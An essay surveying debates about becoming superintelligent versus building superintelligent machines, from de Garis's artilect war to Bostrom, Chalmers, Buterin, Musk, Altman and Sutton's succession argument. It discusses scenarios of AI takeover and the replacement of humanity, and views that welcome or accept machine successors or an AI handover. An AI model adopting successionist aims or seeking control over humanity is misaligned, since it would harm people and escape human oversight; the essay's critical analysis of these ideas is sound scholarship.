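# Should Humanity Become Superintelligent Machines or Only Build Them?

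## Where the question comes from and what its terms mean

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking, whatever material it runs on. Public argument about superintelligence is mostly about machines, and mostly between people who want companies and governments to build them and people who want a ban. People who fear these machines, or look forward to them, can also ask to become one, perhaps through an implant that connects the brain to a computer or a copy of the brain that runs as software.

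Becoming superintelligent machines means turning existing people into superintelligent beings. Building them means creating superintelligent machines that are not continuations of anyone now alive. The two are easy to confuse because both could lead to a world dominated by minds unlike ours, and because some people want the machines mainly as a way to transform themselves. The Australian computer scientist Hugo de Garis presented both options together in writings that began in 1989, although his main subject was different.

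### De Garis's question

De Garis built "artificial brains", circuits of simulated neurons that he evolved by trial and error rather than designed, and he came to worry about where such work might lead. In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones, and that within two generations researchers would know how to use them in brainlike ways. He predicted that one question would then dominate world politics: "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" He called such a machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect", and asked for a world conference on the subject.

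De Garis (1990) gave his reasoning in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, a companion paper written the same year for a philosophy journal. He was worried about a machine that could experiment on its own structure and keep the changes that worked, rather than one that was clever but obedient. The changes would be partly random, and predicting their effects would take more intelligence than humans have. A machine that began with a moral code friendly to people might therefore lose it. He pointed out that human morality also evolved, and that it does not stop people from killing mosquitoes.

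He doubted that a world government would exist in time to enforce a ban, and he expected military rivalry to keep the research going. He also asked whether a ban, if it did hold, should last forever. He used "Cosmists" for people who wanted artilects to be free to evolve, and "Terras", which he later changed to "Terrans", for people who wanted humans to stay dominant on Earth. The only solution he could suggest was to send the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects, though he recognised that the artilects might come back. Nobody in the 1990 paper proposes to become an artilect. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a summary of the scheme for a mailing list, still described only two camps. The Cosmists would flee into space to build their machines, and the Terrans would pursue them.

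People who want to become artilects do appear in *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a draft of the book that de Garis published in 2005. He mentioned them "in passing", as people who hope to avoid the conflict by adding components to their own heads. He thought them naïve, because the plan would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate, which he was sure would not happen. Those who stayed behind would see an altered person as an "artilect in human disguise". He gave the example of a young mother who adds to her baby's brain a grain of material with far more computing capacity than the brain itself. He argued that almost none of the child's thinking would then be human, so the mother would in effect have killed her baby. He called altered people Cyborgs and expected them to make a war more likely, because frightened Terrans could not tell them from ordinary humans at a distance.

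In the draft's glossary he was less sure whether Cyborgs were a third category or a subgroup of the Cosmists, since both groups want artilects to exist, "with the one difference that Cyborgs actually become the artilects". The finished book's title, *The Artilect War: Cosmists vs. Terrans*, doesn't mention Cyborgs, and its subtitle describes a controversy over whether humanity should build the machines.

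### The three camps

In 2008, de Garis presented a short paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The paper, titled *The Artilect War* like his book, finally gave the Cyborgs a section of their own. Even then he wavered over the number of groups, writing of "3 major camps" in the abstract, "two (arguably three)" in the introduction, and "two (possibly three)" a few pages later.

Cosmists, as de Garis described them, want to build artilects. They argue that people live only some eighty years in a universe billions of years old, while artilects could travel through it and understand it as people never will. In their view, building artilects would be a kind of religion for scientists, with humanity as the stepping stone to a higher form of being. De Garis also listed economic and military momentum among the Cosmist arguments, though this is more a reason to expect artilects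 than to want them.

The Terrans want to preserve the human species. Engineers would probably have to evolve artilects, as de Garis evolved his circuits, so nobody could predict how the machines would behave. An advanced one might decide to wipe humans out as pests. Terrans also object that the Cosmists are gambling with other people's lives as well as their own.

Cyborgs want to become artilects by gradually converting their brains, because they would rather experience godlike intelligence themselves than watch machines have it. Some also hope this would end the conflict between the other two camps, since the Terrans would have no one left to defend if every human became an artilect. De Garis gave much the same answer as he had in 2001. He argued that Terrans see little difference between an advanced Cyborg and an artilect, so they would count Cyborgs as enemies too, and seeing more Cyborgs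 in daily life would only bring the fighting closer.

He forecast a war between Terrans and Cosmists late in the twenty-first century that would kill billions of people. The Terrans would strike first because they could not win later. He extrapolated the death toll from those of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. In the 2001 glossary he conceded that the war would probably not happen if machines went from their first signs of intelligence to explosive growth in less than about five years, because people would not have time to form hostile camps.

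So for two decades de Garis asked mainly whether humanity should build superintelligent machines. Becoming them came up as a possible way to avoid that question, but he judged that it would not work. His objection was political, since he argued that becoming machines would not keep the peace. The story of the baby suggests a deeper worry about who would be left afterwards. Neither the objection nor the story settles whether a world of transformed people would be better or worse than a world of new machines.

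His sympathies were split between the two camps he took most seriously. In the 2001 draft he called himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private. To explain his Cosmist side, he imagined a visitor to Earth three billion years ago who alters all the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. Complex life was a disaster for many bacteria, but he thought preventing it would have been a tragedy, because there would have been no Beethoven. According to the summary of a long interview in Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), he is still torn, and "Should humanity build artilects?" is still his central question. The summary lists cyborgs among the other topics.

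### Transhumanism and the ways of becoming

The wish to become more than human is older and broader than de Garis's Cyborgs. It is usually called transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, described transhumanists as people who want enhancement technologies to be widely available and want individuals to have broad discretion over which ones to use. He contrasted them with "bioconservatives", who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature. His description is mostly about permission, which a person could support without wanting to become posthuman. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, called the desirability of becoming posthuman a key premise of the movement.

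A posthuman is a being that descends from humans but has at least one capacity far beyond that of any present human. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts three general kinds of capacity (staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling) and requires that at least one greatly exceed what any current human could attain without new technology. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since someone who stayed vigorous for five hundred years with an ordinary mind would qualify as posthuman.

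Bostrom's formal definition does not mention descent from humans, and he listed transforming humans into posthumans and creating new posthuman beings as separate projects. He also distinguished two claims that people often confuse: that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be very good for us to become posthuman. He noted that a person can believe the first without the second. Such a person has a reason to welcome posthumans but not yet a reason to want to be one. Humans may also struggle to judge the matter from their current position. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom compared humans to chimpanzees, which cannot understand what it is like to have human ambitions or a human philosophy. Humans may be just as poorly placed to imagine a posthuman's concerns.

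Two routes from human to superintelligence come up often. One is merging, which means joining a living brain to machine intelligence so closely that the two work as one mind. "The Merge" is a favourite topic in Silicon Valley, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, an article on the launch of Merge Labs. The company started in January 2026 with $252 million and develops brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a brain and a machine. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, helped fund it. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the lab's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". An interface that lets a person control a computer by thought is still far from joining the two into one mind.

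The other route is uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means copying or moving a mind from a brain to a computer by reproducing the brain's workings. An upload would have no biological body and could, in principle, run faster than a brain or exist in several copies. Uploading therefore raises harder questions than merging does about whether the original person survives.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. De Garis in effect denied in 1990 that anyone could permanently align an artilect, since it would keep rewriting itself. Alignment matters to the debate about building superintelligent machines, and also to many people who want to become posthuman. They expect such a machine to invent the technology that transforms them, so it would have to be built and aligned first.

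### The same split in 2026

The positions de Garis described caught on widely, though his labels for them did not. In 2017, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed something very close to the Cyborgs' peace plan. His essay *The Merge* argues that if two species both want to be "the dominant species on the planet and beyond", they will come into conflict, so the best outcome is probably a merge in which everyone is on one team. He used "merge" loosely, for anything from electrodes in the brain to close friendship with a chatbot. The alternative he saw was that humans would serve as "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* describes a bootloader as a program that prepares a computer for the main program and then has nothing left to do. De Garis's objection to the Cyborgs also applies to Altman's proposal, because a single team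 requires everybody to join at about the same pace.

Elon Musk used the same image in October 2026, but approvingly. In a post reproduced in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humanity. Altman had written in May that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people" and "not entities to replace them". *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) contrasts this statement with Altman's earlier remarks about merging and uploading.

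The clearest recent statement of the split also comes from Émile Torres, a philosopher who opposes both sides. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) objects to a term journalists had begun to use for people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand it the world even if humans went extinct. Torres sees these successionists as one side of a dispute within a single movement, the side that wants new, autonomous machines that would displace humans "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Most of the movement, Torres argues, wants posthumans to be "extensions of us". People would build an aligned superintelligence, use it to merge with machines or upload their minds, and then spread through the universe alongside it. The successionists resemble de Garis's Cosmists, who were ready to risk a similar replacement, though some successionists welcome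 it. The larger group resembles his Cyborgs, except that its members expect to need the artilect before they can become one.

Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, as *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) recounts. Torres argues against the transformers that transformation would end in replacement anyway. Posthumans would find ordinary humans useless, and humans would go on using resources that posthumans wanted, so humans would soon die out. Torres therefore calls both parties "pro-extinctionist". The label refers to what Torres infers would follow from their plans, and many of the people it covers would reject it. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, would probably never say in public that humans should die out, and that some people sincerely want humans and posthumans to coexist, but thinks coexistence would not last. The distinction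 between transformed people and new machines holds whether or not that prediction is right. Torres's stance is much like that of de Garis's Terrans, who see an advanced Cyborg and an artilect as the same threat, except that Torres advocates only debate and persuasion.

The option of becoming machines still gets little attention in many prominent arguments. In an open letter of October 2026 that Torres quoted, the blogger Scott Alexander offered a choice between taking the time to solve alignment and banning smarter-than-human AI forever. A scheme with three camps also has no obvious place for a handover, in which AI gains lasting control over civilisation while humans go on living as humans. Someone could favour a handover without wanting to become a machine or wanting machines to replace humanity.

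People also disagree about whether the choice between becoming and building deserves much attention. Some consider it trivial because, as de Garis's story of the baby suggests, a person with enough machinery added would be nearly all machine, and the small human remainder could hardly matter. Others think every other question about the future depends on it, because we cannot say what we want from the technology until we know whether a good future has to include us in some form. Still others deny that there is any real choice. Altman wrote in 2017 that the process "probably cannot be stopped". In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quoted an employee of a large AI lab who said the same of superintelligence and expected it to leave humanity permanently disempowered. He told her that he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other.

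## The case for becoming superintelligent ourselves

People who want to become superintelligent, rather than only build superintelligent machines, give four main reasons. They think a posthuman life would be better than a human one. They don't want to spend the future as the inferiors of machines. They hope that minds joined to machines would have no reason to fight them. And some want to experience the change themselves instead of watching it. Advocates often treat these reasons as one, but each has its own premises, so a person can accept one without the others.

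### A better life

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom made the fullest case that becoming posthuman could be good for the person who does it. He named health, thinking and feeling as the capacities to extend. He set aside whether the change is possible, what it would cost and how it would affect society. He granted that some posthuman lives would be wretched, but thought most people now alive could benefit from growing into a good one.

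Bostrom asked his readers to imagine the change in stages. The first improvements are still within the human range: a bad knee heals, difficult books begin to make sense, and the person plays saxophone in a jazz band instead of watching four hours of television a day. Much later, the same person celebrates a 170th birthday, having invented new art forms and learned a language, descended from English, for thoughts that unaltered humans cannot have. Bostrom admitted that what comes after that is hard to imagine.

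Bostrom's argument about health starts from how people already behave. They fit airbags in cars and demand higher pay for dangerous work, and most still want to live when they are old. He cited a survey in which only 27% of respondents said they would like to reach 100, but 64% said yes when asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without smoking, alcohol or stress. He suspected that the first question sounded like a mind game, so people gave the answers they thought they ought to give. He also cited a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41% would not trade any of their remaining time for a shorter life in excellent health, and another 28% would give up at most one month in twelve. He argued that the very old are the best judges of whether life at their age is worth continuing, and that most of them want to continue. This has been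 true at every age anyone has reached, so he saw no reason to expect it to change at 120.

On thinking, Bostrom observed that gifted people seem at least as eager as others to improve their gifts. A hundred dollars matters far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a finer ear does not seem to matter less to someone who is already musical. If every gain up to the present human maximum is worth having for its own sake, it would be odd if every gain beyond it were worthless. The evidence is weaker than for health. Bostrom called it anecdotal and raised a good objection in a footnote: people may become excellent musicians because they wanted excellence unusually badly, in which case their appetite for more is little evidence of the value of music.

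He found it hardest to say what would count as better feeling. Young children cannot understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, and he thought all of us might be just as unable to understand emotions that no human brain can produce.

Bostrom supported all this with an argument about how many ways of living are possible. The range open to someone with posthuman capacities is enormously larger than the range open to someone with human ones, so it would be surprising if the human range contained all the best lives. He compared humanity to a tribe in a narrow valley that hears from a sage about the plains, forests and seas beyond the ridge. The tribe would be right to suspect that there are riches out there. But the larger range also has room for worse lives than any human has led, so its size is a better reason to explore it than to expect that the first people to become posthuman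 will do well. Bostrom said that his argument was not a proof and that new information could defeat it.

The most serious objection concerns who would enjoy the better life. Suppose that the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. It does not follow that Bloggs would gain by turning into Haydn, because he would have to lose his memories, goals and personality on the way, and there might be no Bloggs left to benefit. Bostrom replied that a person who becomes posthuman need not lose these things. He thought the case for survival was strongest when

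- the change adds capacities without removing old ones, and happens gradually;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- the person can still use the old capacities from time to time, and keeps old memories and many basic desires;
- many old relationships last, and the change makes sense as part of the person's own life story.

He didn't require all of these. He pointed out that an infant changes at least as radically in becoming an adult, and nobody thinks it bad for a child to grow up.

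Other objectors doubt that a human could benefit from becoming a different kind of being, even one with a better life, just as a clover wouldn't benefit from becoming a rhododendron. Bostrom answered that plants have interests only metaphorically, whereas a person can actually take an interest in becoming something else. He allowed for exceptions. Becoming posthuman might be bad, all things considered, for a man who is devoted to his wife if one of her dearest wishes is that he stay human.

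The comparison with growing up works well for a change that takes decades among old friends. It is less reassuring for someone who would have to change quickly to keep pace with machines, because speed puts several of the listed conditions at risk. Much of the essay also supports something milder than superintelligence, since machines might invent treatments that keep people healthy for longer and give them a happier temperament without changing their intellects. Only the argument about thinking gives a reason to want a superintelligent mind of one's own, and it has the least evidence.

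### Peers or pets

One reason to become superintelligent is to avoid being inferior to machines. This reason depends only on human life getting worse alongside superintelligent machines, not on posthuman life being better in itself. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers saw four options for humans in such a world: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Chalmers compared the possible outcomes first from the standpoint of self-interest. Extinction is obviously bad. In isolation, humans would live with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side or the other had moved into a virtual world. He thought many people would find this unattractive, like a culture that blinds itself to progress elsewhere. Under inferiority, humans and machines would share a world, but not as equals. He doubted this could work if the machines ran enormously faster than people, and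 he thought it would threaten to make human lives much less significant. It might be more bearable if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but even then he much preferred a world in which humans were the machines' peers.

Integration means that people become superintelligent themselves. They might enhance their brains, or emulate a brain on a computer and then enhance the emulation. This could be how superintelligence first arises, or it could come later with the help of machines that people had designed to value human enhancement. Chalmers preferred that integration come first. The maxims in his paper begin with creating human-based AI first if possible, and giving AI human-friendly values if not. He thought people would probably have to give up their biological brains entirely to match the speed of nonbiological systems in the long run, and he discussed separately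 whether anyone would survive that.

Chalmers argued for integration by ruling out the other options, so his conclusion depends on how bad those options are and on whether his list is complete. He assumes that the machines exist, which leaves out the option of not building them. One option on his list, inferiority, also covers very different lives, from that of a caged animal to that of a citizen with secure rights and cleverer neighbours.

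People usually picture humans living under superintelligent machines as animals. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) bases its case for merging with AI on the same fear. Buterin created Ethereum, a blockchain network that many people use for digital money, and has spent years trying to stop any one group from dominating it. That experience made him doubt the popular idea that having many competing AIs would prevent any one of them from taking over. He thought the strongest would pull ahead by improving itself, and that even a stable balance among superintelligent machines would leave humans as their pets.

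Buterin also did not expect humans to stay in charge by giving orders. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes a passage in which he asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and guesses that most adults could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. He also looked for fiction about superintelligence that described a future worth living in. The best-known candidate, Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, disappointed him because the machine Minds make all the decisions that matter and humans act as their pawns.

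Buterin proposed starting with drawing and planning tools that pass work back and forth with a person, instead of taking one instruction and finishing the job alone. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, cutting the delay between a thought and the machine's response from seconds to milliseconds. Biological improvements to the brain, and eventually uploading, would follow. He thought this path could be safer as well as more dignified, since people who take part in every step of a decision have less need to hand the high-level planning to an AI. It would also give engineers something to build, whereas the AI safety movement mostly told them to stop.

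The physicist Michael Nielsen liked Buterin's essay but thought it was wrong about who would end up in control. He argued that technology gives power to the people who make the tools, and that open-source software changes this less than its supporters believe. Hardly anyone is able to rewrite an open-source web browser, even though everyone is allowed to. Someone whose memory or judgement ran on such software would depend on its makers far more than someone who only used it to read web pages. Nielsen feared that people would become "techno-chattel to toolmakers, no matter how benevolent". He thought a superintelligent assistant could rewrite the tools on request, but expected this to return only part of the lost control, because even saying exactly what you want takes rare skill.

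Buterin anticipated some of this. He wanted a security-minded open-source movement to lead the work because he didn't trust companies to write to people's brains, and he conceded that the powerful might get the upgrades first. He replied that every one of these problems is worse with superintelligent machines that act independently of humans. That may be true, but it is only a reason to prefer merging to building such machines, and it doesn't show that merged people would keep the independence he hoped to save.

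*Humanity's Next Leap* makes a similar comparison. It argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance, and that without such limits it is hard to see how humans could keep their "collective grasp on the world" unless they fuse with machines faster.

Buterin still holds his view but now puts more emphasis on choice. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, he said "we've gotta accelerate humans and make ourselves stronger" and described an upload as a running backup of the mind that could restart elsewhere after an accident. The host, Rob Wiblin, told listeners he suspected merging was a vain hope. In February 2026, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Buterin mentioned merging and digitised minds as long-term possibilities for people who want to keep up with silicon minds that think millions of times faster. He hoped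 for a future in which AI had not sent everyone into retirement and authoritarian rulers had not permanently taken power from the public.

### One team

Sam Altman argued in 2017 that humans and machines should merge into one team for the sake of peace. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones and social media feeds steer what people do and feel, while people keep improving the algorithms behind them. He also called for worldwide coordination, which he expected to be slow.

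Within days, Hudson (2017) responded in *We're not in the merge*, pointing out that Altman "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". If superintelligent machines already exist and have their own aims, a merge needs their consent, and machines willing to give it might never have been dangerous. Altman makes this problem worse by using "merge" loosely enough to include friendship with a chatbot, since the person and the chatbot remain separate and can come into conflict.

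Musk's version partly avoids this objection, because he wanted the link in place before the machines became rivals. In 2014 he called AI humanity's greatest existential threat, but by his own account the warnings changed little, so he decided to influence the technology by building some of it. CNN (2017) reported this when he took charge of Neuralink, a company that develops brain implants. In an April 2017 post reproduced by Shen (2017), he wrote that the aim was "to avoid AI becoming other". He meant that an intelligence that forms part of a person's own thinking would not be a separate being with its own goals.

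Musk soon added other reasons. In the 2018 interview behind Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that humans pushed other primates into small habitats and zoos after becoming much smarter than them, and that the same could happen to people. He also hoped that brain implants would spread intelligence widely, so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize digital intelligence. He guessed that the technology was about a decade away. According to Verdict, he said at a Neuralink presentation in 2019 that people would be left behind even if AI was benign, but that a fast enough connection would let them "go along for the ride".

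These remarks contain three separate claims. The first is that a joined machine has no goals of its own to pursue against its user. The second is that people with implants could avoid being overpowered by machines or by the companies that own them. The third, about being left behind, is a worry about status, not conflict. Only the first would bring peace between humans and AI, and it does not follow from a fast connection, because signals can pass quickly between two systems with different goals. Someone would still have to solve the alignment problem by making the machine half share the human half's aims.

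Joined minds could also fight one another. Humans are one species with similar brains, yet they have fought wars throughout their history over who should be in charge. Musk's hope of spreading intelligence widely partly answers this, since a world where many people have the upgrade may be safer than one where a single government does. But that hope relies on a balance of power, and Buterin's doubts about many competing AIs would seem to apply to many competing augmented people too, if the first to upgrade could use their lead to upgrade again.

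Timing therefore matters a lot. Musk told the podcast host Lex Fridman that things would become "extremely unstable" once digital superintelligence arrived, and that Neuralink needed to achieve its brain-computer link before then or soon after, Inverse reported. He later posted "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em" as Neuralink's mission statement, though Business Insider noted that the first devices were meant to help paralysed people control phones and computers. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) said Musk saw such medical uses as a stepping stone to the larger goal of merging with AI.

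Both men have since shifted emphasis. Altman helped found Merge Labs, a rival to Neuralink that The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* linked to his 2017 essay. But in 2026 he wrote of tools that elevate people, and no longer of a single team. That year Musk spoke approvingly of humanity as a bootloader, which is hard to reconcile with his old aim of keeping AI from becoming something other than us.

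### Living the change

De Garis's Cyborgs wanted to have godlike intelligence themselves. A Cyborg would still feel that something was missing even if machines were certain to be kind, humans kept their dignity beside them, and ordinary human life stayed as good as ever. A music lover may likewise not be satisfied to hear that there are excellent concerts in another city.

Bostrom expressed this wish in *Letter from Utopia* (2007), in which a possible future being writes to present-day humans. The being describes the challenge as "one of self-transformation" and tells the readers to grow up. It says technology alone will not get them to Utopia, because they would need new capacities to experience life there. The essay on becoming posthuman opens with a similar thought from the philosopher George Berkeley, that anyone who had known what it was to be an angel for one hour would hate returning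 to the brightest throne in this world more than we would hate going down into a dungeon.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has done more than anyone to popularize the wish to become superintelligent. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that tiny robots in the bloodstream would connect the brain to computers and that the nonbiological part of human thinking would come to outweigh the biological part. By 2045, he predicted, the change would be too deep to see beyond, a moment he called the Singularity. He expected the distinction between human and machine to disappear, but he thought the result would still be human because he considered going beyond limits characteristic of humans. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, he kept the date and predicted that people would have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by then. Kurzweil also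 wrote at length about how to stay healthy long enough to be there, which would matter much less to someone who only wanted superintelligence to exist.

In Kurzweil's view, humanity hardly has to choose between becoming superintelligent machines and building them, because the machines are additions to people from the start. This is true only if people and machines stay connected. If machines reach superintelligence while the brain link is still a medical device, they will have done so separately from people, whatever happens to people afterwards.

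A critic can also ask how anybody could want an experience that nobody can imagine. The comparison with romantic love offers a partial answer, since children look forward to adult life without understanding it. But children live among adults who can tell them the change was worth it, and there are no posthumans to tell us the same. Bostrom himself warned against taking human nature as a guide to what is good, noting that it contains much that deserves no respect and that people have also fiercely resisted new inventions. Kurzweil's point about going beyond limits therefore cannot show on its own that the experience is worth wanting.

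De Garis's Cosmists would object that if the experience is so valuable, it is just as valuable when a machine has it, and a person who insists on having it themselves is merely being selfish. Someone who wants to experience the change firsthand can accept that charge without much embarrassment. People also want to fall in love themselves, and knowing that others do is no comfort to them. But this preference gives a reason to become superintelligent only to those who share it.

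### How transhumanists divide

Many transhumanists feel differently. Some want longer and healthier lives and have no view on becoming machines. In the earlier essay on transhumanist values, Bostrom wondered what Beethoven or Goethe might have created had they kept their health and vigour until today. One can share that regret without wanting Beethoven to have become a machine. Bostrom also defined a transhumanist as someone who accepts transhumanism, whatever that person's own plans.

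More and Vita-More (2013) collected several of transhumanism's basic texts, which differ on what kind of claim the movement makes. The *Transhumanist Declaration*, which a group of authors drafted in 1998 and later revised, favours wide personal choice about using techniques such as life extension and memory enhancement. It asks people to care about the well-being of future artificial minds as well as humans and animals. It does not call on anyone to become a machine or to build a superintelligent one.

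In the same volume, the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg defended becoming superintelligent as a right. He called this right morphological freedom, a term Max More had introduced in the 1990s, and defined it as the right to modify one's own body as one wishes. Sandberg derived it from rights that most people already accept. People have a right to live and to seek happiness in their own way, which they cannot do without control over their own bodies, and that control includes changing them. The right is negative, so others must not interfere but need not pay or help. It also protects people who refuse modification, and Sandberg thought disabled people, for example, could appeal to it if they were pressured to accept a treatment that would make them more like everyone else.

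More himself came closer to treating change as something people ought to pursue. From the 1990s, his Extropian principles, a code for an early branch of the movement, made continual self-transformation an ideal. The principles also included self-direction and an open society, so he was urging people to improve themselves, not proposing to force them to. His definition of transhumanism includes carrying the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form, which new machines could do as well as transformed people could.

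Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, included both building superintelligent machines and becoming them in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). He took the name "Cosmist" from a Russian tradition of thought about humanity's future in space, and his Cosmists differ from de Garis's. The book opens with a list of convictions, including that humans will merge with technology, that people will develop both sentient AI and uploading, and that some uploads will choose to merge with one another and with AIs. Goertzel has spent much of his career trying to build machines with general intelligence. He saw no need to choose between building such machines and becoming one, and he thought individuals should decide for themselves whether to leave biology behind.

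Most of these writers leave the decision to the individual, which creates a problem for the argument about one team. The peace Altman hopes for requires nearly everyone to merge, but the morphological freedom Sandberg defends allows anyone to decline. If a large minority stayed human, the two groups Altman feared would still exist, and the division would pass to the next generation if parents were normally free to choose enhancements for their children, as Bostrom suggests. Morphological freedom also covers only what people do to themselves, and a person who becomes superintelligent changes the position of everyone who does not. Anyone who relies on this right to become superintelligent would have to explain why those other people have no say, and arguments drawn from tattoos, surgery or memory drugs do not explain that.

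## The case for building machines that succeed us or govern us

People who want to become superintelligent assume that somebody now alive should be part of whatever comes next. Some people don't assume this. Successionists think machines could be worthy heirs to humanity even if they aren't continuations of any person, and others favour handing control to an AI they trust.

Critics often conflate succession with handover, and the blogger Scott Alexander tried to distinguish them in an October 2026 essay, *Against Against Handover*. As Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the distinction, successionists want AI to rule the Earth even at the expense of human interests, while handoverists put human interests first and suspect that aligned AIs in control would serve those interests best. Alexander found handover plausible and thought almost everyone in AI safety opposed succession. Successionists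 have to show that the machines would be worth more than what they displace, and handoverists that people can trust a machine with power they may never get back.

### Machines as descendants

De Garis's Cosmists judge a future by the intelligence in it and what that intelligence achieves, so they have no reason to care whether any of the minds used to be human. His story about bacteria follows the same logic, valuing complex life because it produced Beethoven, regardless of any harm to the bacteria. But unlike humans, who have wishes about their own future, bacteria want nothing, so nobody could have wronged them by letting complex life evolve. The biology also fits the Cosmists' case poorly, because complex cells arose when one microbe began living inside another and the two became a single organism, which looks more like a merger than a replacement.

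The roboticist Hans Moravec considered intelligent machines part of the human family. In 1987 he wrote that machines would grow into something beyond all we know and that we could take pride "when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Wright 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*). In *Mind Children* (1988), he argued that most of what one human generation passes to the next is now culture, not genes, and that machines can inherit culture. Today's language models fit this idea better than any robot of the 1980s did, because they learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. Moravec also expected human minds to move into machines, and he was content to count both the transferred minds and the new ones as humanity's children.

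The comparison of machine successors to children is partly right. Parents don't ask their children to be copies of them. Adoptive parents share no recent ancestry with their children and love them no less, and many people hope their children will surpass them. If we can care about heirs like these, it would be strange to insist that the future is worthless unless we live to see it.

The comparison between machine successors and children is weaker when the machines replace people. Children take over slowly, as their parents age and die of other causes, and nobody thinks that being cleverer entitles a child to speed this up. A company that builds a successor also makes a decision for everybody else's children, while a couple who have a baby decide only for their own family. And parents can expect a newborn to grow up with roughly human affections because it has a human brain, but engineers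 have no such assurance about a machine. A successionist could reply that the machines might be gentle, letting people live out their lives and have fewer children until none were born. That would answer the most serious part of the objection, but somebody would first have to know how to build such machines, and people who wanted grandchildren would still lose something they cared about.

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thought the wish to keep humans in charge was a prejudice. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes Page arguing about this with Elon Musk at a party in California. Page held that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people left digital minds free. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that the machines wouldn't destroy everything people care about, and at times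 Page accused him of being a "speciesist".

The word "speciesist" comes from the debate about animals, where it describes someone who discounts a creature's suffering because of its species. It would fairly describe anyone who thought that a feeling machine's pain didn't count. But a person can give a machine's pain full weight and still object to being replaced by the machine, just as a person can oppose cruelty to wolves without letting them take over the village. Page needed the further claim that the machines' lives would be so much better than ours that we ought to make room for them, and calling Musk a speciesist does not establish that claim.

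According to Teslo, Musk first became interested in AI as a way to fight Page's view, but now seems to have accepted it. She cites his "biological bootloader" post of October 2026. The post is ambiguous, because a bootloader doesn't have to be deleted after it has run, and Musk may have meant only that humanity will have achieved something great. Parekh places him among the resigned, because in 2015 Musk feared that people would end up as an AI's pet Labrador and this year he accepted it. Since a pet is still alive, on that reading Musk has moved towards handover, not extinction.

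### The argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on machines that learn from reward, made the most orderly argument for succession. He presented it in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, and restated it in 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It has four steps:

- humanity has no single government or shared view of how the world should be run;
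- researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works;
- they will not stop at the human level;
- over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that power will pass to digital intelligence or to augmented humans. Nothing in the four steps favours new machines over transformed people, so someone who accepts all four could respond by trying to become superintelligent as quickly as possible.

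He also thought people should welcome the change. He placed it among the great transitions in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life, and he said it was up to us whether to regard the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. This claim is separate from the four steps, because a change can be inevitable without being welcome. Death is inevitable, and doctors are still right to postpone it. Sutton's defenders can answer that if nobody can prevent succession, people do better to prepare for it than to resist it, and that machines people have tried to suppress may be harder to live with. That is sensible advice if the premise is true, but a person could follow it and still think succession a calamity.

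The premise also lacks a timescale. Sutton's steps are compatible with succession in ten years or in ten thousand, and people now alive would have much to decide only if it came in ten. His first step may be weaker than it looks, because slowing AI would not require a world government that agreed about everything. Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies can design the most advanced chips and only a few factories can make them. On the other hand, Wright reports that when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026 and Altman and Musk quickly endorsed it, President Trump dismissed the idea as a "SICK conspiracy" to benefit China. Wright also notes that the usual reason for racing, that a rival will otherwise build superintelligence first, assumes that somebody is bound to build it.

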